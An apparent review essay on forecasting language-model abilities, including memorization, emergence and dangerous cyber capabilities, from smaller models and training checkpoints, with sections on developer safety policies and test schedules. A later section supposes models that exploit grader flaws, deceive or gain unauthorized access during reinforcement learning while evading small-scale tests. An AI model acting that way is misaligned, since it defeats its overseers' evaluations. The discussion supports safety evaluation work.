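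Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next in ways that don't last. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They tested whether models benefit from a brief warm-up on artificial text, such as sequences of matching brackets, before ordinary training. They made 12 comparisons between runs with and without the warm-up, one for each combination of three model sizes and four text mixtures.

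One of their tests was BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The team measured the effect of the warm-up at the last checkpoint, and also averaged it over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The two results had opposite signs in six of the 12 comparisons. When the team started the averaging earlier or later, five or six comparisons still had opposite signs. One 500M model seemed to gain 2.9 points from the warm-up at the last checkpoint but lost 0.3 on average over the six, and only two of the six showed any gain.

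The mean score on ten ordinary tests, such as science questions and reading comprehension, was much steadier. The last checkpoint and the average never had opposite signs in the 12 comparisons, and they differed by about half a point, compared with 1.5 points for grammar. Combining many tests cancels some of the noise, but a developer worried about one hazard may have only one or two relevant tests.

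The grammar results did not stabilize with longer training. In a pair of 3B runs on web text, the warm-up seemed to help by 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens, but to hurt by 0.7 points after 84 billion and by 15.5 after 100 billion. Someone who had tested only one of these checkpoints could have concluded that the warm-up helped, made little difference, or hurt a lot.

Averaging several checkpoints helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so neighbouring scores tend to be too high or too low together. If n scores each have variance s², and every pair has a correlation of r, then:

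variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the scores of six checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.58 s², compared with 0.17 s² for six independent scores. The six checkpoints then provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so averaging over them can't show how the results would differ with another seed. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one of their 3B comparisons with three seeds. The average effect of the warm-up on the ten ordinary tests varied little across seeds, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on grammar changed sign between seeds, at −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9.

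Averaging over a long stretch of training also hides when an ability appeared. If a score jumps from 0 to 60 between the third and fourth of six checkpoints, the average is 30, a score the model didn't get at any checkpoint. A developer trying to date such a jump would do better to test closely spaced checkpoints with more questions than to average over a longer period.

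## Smaller models or earlier checkpoints: which predicts better?

To predict how a large model will turn out, a forecaster can test smaller models that have finished training, or test the large model itself partway through training. Several studies have tried both methods and compared the forecasts with the finished model. Most predict an endpoint, such as the final loss or test score. Fewer try to predict when in training an ability will appear, and the best evidence for predicting one isn't always the best for predicting the other.

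### Which passages will a model memorize?

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict which passages the 12B Pythia model would memorize.

They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. If the model's next 32 tokens matched the original exactly, they counted the sequence as memorized. By this test, the finished 12B model had memorized 1.62% of its roughly 146 million training sequences, or about 2.4 million.

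To make a forecast, they ran the same test on a cheaper model and predicted that the finished 12B model would memorize the same sequences. The cheaper model was either a smaller Pythia model that had finished training or an early checkpoint of the 12B model. They scored the forecasts in two ways:

precision = correct predictions / all sequences predicted to be memorized

recall = correct predictions / all sequences the finished 12B model memorized

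The finished 1.4B model had memorized 554 of every 1,000 sequences that the 12B model memorized, a recall of 0.554. It had also memorized about 44 that the 12B model had not, for a precision of 0.926. Biderman and colleagues cared more about recall because a missed sequence could mean paying for the full run and ending up with a model that leaks private text, whereas a false alarm might make a developer abandon a cheap trial run.

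The table shows both kinds of forecast in order of cost, with compute calculated by the 6ND rule.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.197 |
| Finished 410M | 3% | 0.94 | 0.401 |
| Finished 1B | 8% | 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Finished 1.4B | 12% | 0.93 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B | 23% | 0.91 | 0.658 |
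| 12B checkpoint | 30% | 0.92 | 0.575 |
| 12B checkpoint | 45% | 0.91 | 0.641 |
| Finished 6.9B | 58% | 0.88 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.91 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.94 | 0.916 |

On these figures, the finished models have better recall for the compute they use. The 2.8B model had higher recall than a 12B checkpoint that had used about twice as much compute. At 58% of the compute, the finished 6.9B model had a recall of 0.795 and the checkpoint 0.711, though the checkpoint had slightly fewer false positives.

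The advantage of small models depends on the compute budget. Biderman and colleagues also compared partly trained models of every size. With less than about 1% of the full run's compute, briefly training a larger model gave better predictions. Between 1% and 10%, size made no difference, and above 10% the smallest model that could use up the budget gave the best predictions.

Both kinds of forecast seem to miss so much because they pick too few sequences, although most of their picks are right. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the predicting model memorized as a share of the number the finished 12B model memorized. This share is about 60% for the finished 1.4B model, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.60 even if every prediction had been right. For the earliest 12B checkpoint, the share is about 54%. A looser test, such as flagging any sequence where the predicting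 model gets most of the 32 tokens right, would raise recall but also produce more false alarms.

### Do both forecasts cover the same sequences?

The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the two kinds of forecast may cover different sequences. When Biderman and colleagues compared checkpoints, they looked only at the first 23 million sequences, since the earliest checkpoint had not trained on any others. The checkpoints' recall figures probably cover only those sequences too. Otherwise, a checkpoint that had trained on 16% of the data would have had to memorize half of all the sequences the finished model memorized, which is possible only if the data contains a great many duplicates. The paper mentions no such limit for the smaller models, which had trained on the whole dataset.

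A gap of five points, like the one between the 1.4B model and the earliest checkpoint, could therefore come from the choice of sequences. The comparison on deduplicated data is another reason for caution, because there the finished 1.4B model and the earliest checkpoint almost tied, with recalls of 0.535 and 0.523. At 58% of the compute, the gap was as large as in the earlier comparison, with a recall of 0.807 for the finished 6.9B model and 0.724 for the checkpoint.

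A checkpoint also can't have memorized a passage it hasn't yet trained on, so this test is of little use for text that comes later in the run. An early draft of the paper recommended moving sensitive text to the start of training, on the assumption that a sequence's position doesn't affect whether the model memorizes it. Later work, cited in Biderman and colleagues' 2026 position paper, contradicts this assumption by showing that models are more likely to memorize text they encounter late in training. Moving sensitive text to the start might therefore protect it somewhat, but the early checkpoints would be less useful for predicting memorization of the text that follows.

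### A corrected result

The early draft swapped precision and recall for the 12B checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint had a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.500, but the draft reported a recall of more than 0.91 from the start. It concluded that checkpoints were much better predictors than smaller models, the opposite of the later conclusion.

In the corrected paper, Biderman and colleagues conclude that neither method works with little compute. Even the finished 6.9B model, which took more than half the compute of the 12B run, missed a fifth of the sequences the 12B model memorized. The finished 1.4B model missed more than a million.

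The position paper, by some of the same researchers, still states the draft's conclusion that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller finished models, although the corrected tables don't support it. Elsewhere the paper more accurately describes the 2023 method as insufficient and the question as still open. A forecaster who read only the first passage would choose the wrong method for most budgets.

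### Getting more out of a checkpoint

An exact-match test may discard much of the information in a checkpoint. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied 128 sequences for each of several Pythia models. The finished model had memorized half of the sequences, and both halves had the same mix of common and rare sequences.

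In the 1B model, the average loss on the memorized sequences diverged from the average loss on the others within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. This happened even for sequences that occur at most five times in the training data, and the model had probably not yet trained on most of those sequences. If so, the early difference reflects how easy the text is to learn, and a checkpoint could help predict memorization of text that the model has not yet trained on.

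Eichin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort the sequences using measurements from a single checkpoint. One measurement was the loss, and others described how the model would respond to training on the sequence, such as whether the resulting parameter update would point in the direction that lowers the loss on that sequence.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy from loss alone | Accuracy with all measurements |
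|---|---|---|
| 1B model, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| 6.9B model, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

These results aren't comparable with the recall of 0.500 at 16% of the run, although they look much better and come from step 10,000, only 7% of the way through. Half the sequences in this test were memorized, compared with fewer than 2% in the full dataset. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of memorized sequences and 10% of the rest. In a balanced sample, 90% of the sequences it flags would be memorized. In the full dataset, where 1.62% of sequences are memorized, only about 13% would be.

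The team describes the classifier as a proof of concept, and computing its measurements for the whole dataset would be infeasible. The study shows that checkpoints contain more information than the 2023 test extracted. It does not show that they predict better than finished smaller models, because the team did not test smaller models as predictors.

They also found a problem with the exact-match test. When they repeated it, between 10% and 20% of the sequences that the 2023 study had listed as memorized failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A single wrong token is enough to change the result. Some of the misses in the original forecasts may therefore be noise that no predictor could have avoided.

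### Other endpoints

Most forecasts concern averages rather than memorization of individual passages. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked text collections for the 1B DataDecide models, intermediate checkpoints predicted the ranking as well as finished models that had used the same compute. The tie is somewhat surprising because *EvoLM* (2025) reports that checkpoints score worse than models trained to stop at the same token count. A likely explanation for the tie is that every collection's checkpoint has the same handicap, which largely cancels when a developer only wants to rank the collections.

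On one test, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, only checkpoints from the large model's own 1B runs predicted the better collection much more often than a coin toss would, and no smaller model did.

The predictions also depended on how the researchers scored the small models. On two coding tests, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to show which collection was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models assigned to correct solutions, the researchers predicted the better collection about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics tests.

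A developer can predict a large model's final loss by starting the run and extrapolating from its early checkpoints. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) examined this option using data from 485 models and found that a reliable estimate can require up to 30% of the run. The same compute could train a model 30% as large in full, on the same number of tokens.

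Using smaller models can take less compute, but how well they predict a larger model varies between families. The checkpoints of a single 1B OLMo model predicted the loss of the 7B model to within 1%, after the researchers borrowed the constants for the effect of size from another family. Extrapolating to the 175B OPT model gave an error of 37% from models of up to 8.7B parameters, 25% from models of up to 13B and 15% from models of up to 30B.

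The best forecasts of loss used both smaller models and earlier checkpoints. Models close in size to the target generally predicted best, but losses varied by up to 4% between seeds, so several small models were sometimes better than one large one. Adding the small models' intermediate checkpoints improved the forecasts substantially, provided the researchers discarded roughly the first tenth of each run.

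*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) pools checkpoints in a similar way to predict how often a model will solve a problem. On the benchmark it tested, forecasts were useful when the lower-compute models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only checkpoints below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

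### Predicting when an ability will appear

To predict when an ability will appear, a forecaster needs some earlier sign of it within the training run. Howe looked for such a sign of copying by induction heads.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before it. In the "Marie Curie" example, the previous-token head records at "Curie" that the preceding token was "Marie", and the induction head uses that record when "Marie" appears again. The previous-token head has to form first, so it can serve as a precursor.

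Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty were two-layer models that differed only in their seeds, and all 30 learned to copy. He set up the other 15 so that learning induction was impossible or pointless. His rule raised an alarm when a model's previous-token score reached 0.10, on a scale where 1 means a head attends only to the preceding token.

The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model could copy, or about 15% of the time it took to learn. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the 30 models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would predict the same learning time for all 30 runs, since their settings were identical.

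A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so in effect it detected the ability as it appeared. The two rules would look equally good if judged by correlation alone, but a developer who needs time to prepare needs early warning as much as an accurate ranking.

Howe then set the rule to predict that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs without changing it. The prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model whose training text contained less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language.

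But the fixed delay failed when he changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and ability more than twice as long. Across 80 runs, the ratio was steadier than the gap, with the alarm typically coming 84% of the way to the ability. This gives a different rule:

step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. He also fixed this rule before testing it, and it was right in all five runs at a new learning rate. If the ratio held in large models, which no one has shown, the alarm for an ability that appeared on day 50 of a run would come on about day 42.

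### Why false alarms need runs that fail

The earliest step at which any of Howe's 30 ordinary runs learned to copy was 5,650. A rule that raised an alarm at step 4,650 in every run, without looking at the model, would have given at least 1,000 steps of warning each time. The rule would look excellent because it could not have been wrong in any of these runs.

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the ability never appears:

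false-alarm rate = failed runs with an alarm / all failed runs

The false-alarm rate is undefined if every run succeeds, because there are no failed runs to divide by. A run that stopped too early is a poor substitute for a failed one, because an alarm in it might have proved right with more training. Howe therefore built runs in which induction could not form. Ten used text without repetition, which gave the models nothing to copy, and five used models with one layer, whereas induction needs two. The precursor rule raised no alarms in these 15 runs.

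He then designed a language to make his own rule fail. In it, the best prediction of the next token depended on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even without any copying. In ten runs where the models could not learn induction, this precursor still formed for that other purpose, and the rule gave a false alarm every time.

Howe raised an alarm only when the precursor and a second sign, slight early improvement at copying, were both present at the same evaluation. This rule produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn. With only ten blocked runs, though, even a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms.

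Changes in the training method can also make a warning system fail. In a separate set of 466 runs, Howe studied grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. A monitor that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning with few false alarms, but it stopped giving advance warning when he changed the training method. The new method disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down.

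This evidence comes from small models and mostly concerns a single ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most dangerous capabilities. Public suites can't fill the gap because they include no matching runs in which the ability was blocked. Developers could create such runs on a smaller scale by removing the relevant training text, much as O'Brien and colleagues did, for other reasons, with text on hazardous biology.

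### Finding an ability before it shows

A forecaster can't find Du and colleagues' loss threshold from models that all still score no better than guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address this by fine-tuning the weaker models on the task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss than one given only a few examples in its prompt, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models start to succeed.

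They describe a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the ability emerges, and A sets how fast the score rises once the loss falls below E. A second formula describes how E depends on n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(n) = k × (log n)^a + C

The team gets the constants k, a and C by fine-tuning many checkpoints on different amounts of data. They then reduce n to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, and the formula gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

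To test this, they fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3B OpenLLaMA model and compared the predictions with 7B and 13B models from the same family. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They also left out later 3B checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU and grade-school mathematics, they could forecast the ability using models trained with up to about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show it. On tests of common sense and grammar, they needed models trained with up to about half.

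The method uses checkpoints from a small model's run to predict what larger models will do, so it combines the two kinds of evidence. Snell and colleagues found that these checkpoints worked as well as separate models of different sizes would have, because models with the same loss scored about the same even after fine-tuning. The forecast therefore depends on premise 2, that equal loss means equal capability. It also depends on the training data. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, became able to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss on a shared test text than the first series did.

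The team also tried a harder case, the APPS set of programming problems, on which all three Llama 2 models scored close to zero. The formulas predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Meta never trained such a model, so no one can check the forecast. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

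The method predicts a level of loss, and converting that loss to a point in training can magnify a small error. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to emerge at the loss that a 7B model reaches after 200 billion tokens. Under the refitted loss law, an error of 0.1 in either direction, which Snell and colleagues would still count as a success, means the ability could emerge anywhere from about 50 billion to 3.6 trillion tokens. An error of 0.02 narrows the range to 143–293 billion tokens, but the upper end is still about twice the lower.

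## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A developer about to train a larger model may want to know whether the finished model will have a dangerous capability, when in training the capability will appear, and whether the latest checkpoint already has it. A trend across finished models is direct evidence only about the first of these.

| Question | What a trend across finished models offers | What else the developer needs |
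|---|---|---|
| Will the next finished model have the capability? | An estimate, if the new recipe resembles the old ones | Smaller models trained with the new recipe |
| When in training will it appear? | No date without the stand-in inference | Checkpoints from the run, and a known precursor if there is one |
| Does the latest checkpoint have it? | A rough expectation | A test of that checkpoint, with good elicitation |

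A trend can correctly predict that the next model will break into a test network in 60% of attempts without showing when in training the model will first reach that rate. That could happen a fifth of the way through pretraining or in the last week of post-training. Many published forecasts also plot scores against release date. Intermediate checkpoints have no release date, so they can't be placed on these graphs.

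### One scale for many tests

Models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale. They fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ gives a score of 50% when C equals D. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 then implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 a score of 93%. Harder tests separate the two models more clearly.

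The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the original data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also converted capability into a time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate, such as half the time. The conversion is:

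horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. A capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Because the horizon grows exponentially with capability, small errors in capability become large errors in the horizon. Extending the trend three years to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

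Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its index score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A hazardous skill could likewise be stronger or weaker than the index suggests, especially if the developer has filtered the training data.

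Developers already use such indices in safety decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes how Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its danger thresholds, because an earlier model, Mythos, had not crossed them and Anthropic judged the two about equally capable. Anthropic's capability index supported the comparison. Comparing two finished models avoids most of the problems with checkpoints, but models with the same index score can still differ in a narrow skill.

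### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well models would perform as agents with software tools. Their method has two stages:

Elo = c × (release date) + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The constants c, d, e and f come from past data. The team fitted the first line only to models that were the best of their time, and the second to all the models.

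They compared six methods on 38 older models, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. The method above had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when they predicted scores directly from compute. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points. Release date probably works well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute.

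The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (problems from hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches human experts). For light elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues gave every model the same simple tools on the first two tests. For strong elicitation, they added the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools, while the best public system built on it solved 62%.

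Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives outcomes for the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about that year.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, light elicitation | Pimpale and colleagues, strong elicitation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

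With strong elicitation, the forecast was about six points too high for software and 16 points too low for hacking. The RE-Bench forecast was also too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because METR had put little effort into elicitation. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks.

The team's estimates of when models would reach a given score are closer to what a developer needs. The team expected a Cybench score of 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported 93% in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, two months before the interval began, though it ran only 37 of the 40 problems. For RE-Bench, the team expected expert level around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but an interval of almost eight years is likely to contain the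 outcome and is little help to a developer in planning.

Cybench is the closest of the three tests to a dangerous capability, and both the statistical trend and the survey respondents underestimated scores on it. One test is not enough to show that forecasts of dangerous capabilities are generally too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on that test, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%.

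Overall, the record supports using these forecasts to plan for the next finished model. They cost almost nothing and need no access to a developer's private data, and most were accurate enough to show that the tests would soon become too easy. A government institute can use them to decide whether to build a harder test without knowing when in training a model will pass the current one.

### From no successes to every run

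The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

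*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The finished models' scores alone would have given a forecaster little information, because a trend fitted to models that all score zero is flat.

The underlying ability may have changed less than the scores suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its true success rate could still be as low as about 76% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). If Sol failed 12 times out of 12, its true rate could be as high as 22%. On an attack with 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 93% to 99% would be enough to move the overall rate from 22% to 76%.

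Graded tests support this reading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On these tests, Sol already had part of the ability, and Astra still lacked the highest level of it. The improvement is large, but it doesn't look like a jump from no ability to full ability.

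These results can't show when the change occurred during Astra's training. The ability to solve Zero Energy might have appeared during pretraining and become visible only with post-training, or reinforcement learning might have produced most of it. Sol and Astra also differ in how they were trained, not just in scale. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes changes ranging from what the pretraining data contained to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. OpenAI made those changes to improve the model's alignment, but they still make the comparison a poor guide to how either model developed.

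Public comparisons between two versions of the same model are rare. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On AISI's easier range, The Last Ones, an earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer one in six of ten. If the two were equally capable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. In three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. A forecaster would need to know how much and what kind of training separated the two checkpoints to estimate a rate of improvement from these results.

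OpenAI tested whether Astra was already dangerous. Before the release, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, because the model had done so well in preliminary evaluations. It tightened security at that point. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. No trend across earlier models could have settled this, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

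### What smaller runs can show about a larger one

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that models act as their developers intend. Using small runs to judge a large one depends on most of the same premises as predicting a cyber score, although OpenAI was not trying to make such a prediction.

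"Smaller-scale" could mean smaller models or shorter runs of the same model, and each kind of evidence depends on different assumptions. Evidence from smaller models applies to a large one only if reinforcement learning changes both in the same way. The tasks, grading and earlier training must also match, and the tests must detect bad behaviour equally well at both sizes. This last condition is hard to meet because a small model that can't find a flaw in its grading system will look as well behaved as a large model that finds the flaw and doesn't exploit it.

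A developer can avoid the differences between models by forecasting from shorter runs of the same model. The developer must then assume that behaviour late in the run will resemble behaviour early on, which is doubtful when abilities can appear between two neighbouring checkpoints. For example, a model might start to exploit a flaw in its grader only after it becomes skilled enough to notice the flaw.

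In both cases, a bad result in a small run is more informative than a good one. If a small run produces deception or unauthorized access, OpenAI has a reason to delay the large run and something specific to fix. If it produces neither, the large run might still produce one or both. The company can reduce this risk by increasing the scale in steps and repeating the tests at each step, so it never has to extrapolate far.

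### Why reinforcement learning weakens older trends

Pimpale and colleagues fitted nearly all their forecasts to models whose progress came mainly from pretraining. They warned that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1, might improve faster than forecast. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

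A forecaster who knew only how much compute went into pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o1 in the wrong order. OpenAI mainly scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5, and Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09, which is 0.32 above GPT-4o. They estimate the strongest version of o1 at 2.28, or 0.51 above GPT-4o. Part of o1's advantage comes from spending more computation on each answer, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure what reinforcement learning adds.

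Compute is harder to define in reinforcement learning. The 6ND rule covers training on existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its attempts, which takes about 2N operations per token. Training on them takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is about 8N operations per token. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts, the total rises to about 14N per token used for training. Two runs with equal compute can therefore give a model very different amounts of training.

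Matching models on loss doesn't solve the problem. Pretrained models can all be compared on how well they predict the same text, but the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the tasks and graders a developer chooses, so a reward of 0.7 in one run may mean something quite different in another. A model's loss on ordinary text might also hardly change while the model becomes much better at attacking networks.

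Reinforcement learning can also magnify small differences in starting ability. With a pass-or-fail grade, a model learns little from a task that it never solves. If it solves the task with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 64 attempts, this chance is 6% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, 47% for one that succeeds once in a hundred and 96% for one that succeeds once in twenty. The first model would rarely have a success to learn from, while the third almost always would. But the third model would fail every attempt in a 12-attempt test more than half the time, so testers could easily mistake it for the first. Developers can reduce the first model's disadvantage in training by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks.

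The calculation suggests that a small model's reinforcement-learning run could stay flat while a slightly stronger model improves quickly. This inference rests on arithmetic, not a measured scaling law. Cyber scores have risen fast. On Cybench, Anthropic's models went from 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 79% (Opus 4.5) to 93% (Opus 4.6). The rise is consistent with the calculation, but also with better pretraining, better tools and more computation per answer. To separate these causes, researchers would need reinforcement-learning runs of several sizes with frequent checkpoints, and public suites contain few post-training checkpoints.

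### When the rules call for a test

Some developers have tied safety testing to effective compute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it showed a gain on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

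Suppose a developer applies a fourfold rule to the checkpoints of a single run, with no change in methods. She tests after 1 unit of compute, then after 4 and 16, and the next test is due at 64. If the run ends just before that, the last test took place a quarter of the way through, and three quarters of the compute came after it. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, like the original Apertus runs, the last test could come at 3.75 trillion. For any interval k between tests:

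largest untested share of the run = 1 − 1/k

Testing at every doubling reduces the largest untested share to half, and testing at every 25% increase reduces it to a fifth.

Shorter intervals don't help catch abrupt changes at the end of training. The 32B version of OLMo 2 doubled its score on how-to procedures during mid-training, which took less than a tenth of the base model's compute. A rule based on raw compute would not have triggered a test during that stage, even with an interval of 25%. Developers therefore also need to test whenever the data, the learning-rate schedule or the training method changes.

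Anthropic's version avoided part of this problem because it measured effective compute through test performance. A jump in performance after annealing could count as a fourfold gain even if annealing took little computation, but someone had to run the automated tests to notice it. Converting a score into effective compute also requires a trend across models, so the rule itself can rely on the stand-in inference. For example, a checkpoint might score as well as a finished model with 3.5 times the reference compute, while an annealed copy would match one with 4.5 times. The checkpoint would be below the fourfold limit, although a short annealing run would take it over.

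Anthropic has since changed its approach. Explaining version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic now publishes reports on overall risk every three to six months. The 32B OLMo 3 run took about 56 days, so a run of that length could start and finish between two reports, though Anthropic can test more often than it publishes.

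Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers one form of this threshold met if the company observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. The earlier rate must cover at least three model generations. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year. The threshold concerns successive finished models, so a capability index suits it, but the index can't show when a particular training run becomes dangerous.

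OpenAI also uses a finished model as a reference point. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". A new model starts training below that level and passes it at an unknown point. OpenAI can either test the model often enough to find that point or monitor the run from the beginning, which doesn't require a forecast.

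The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers more discretion, letting companies that sign it choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations during a model's life, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. A company could comply by evaluating after each fourfold increase in compute or much more often, so the protection depends on the schedule it chooses.

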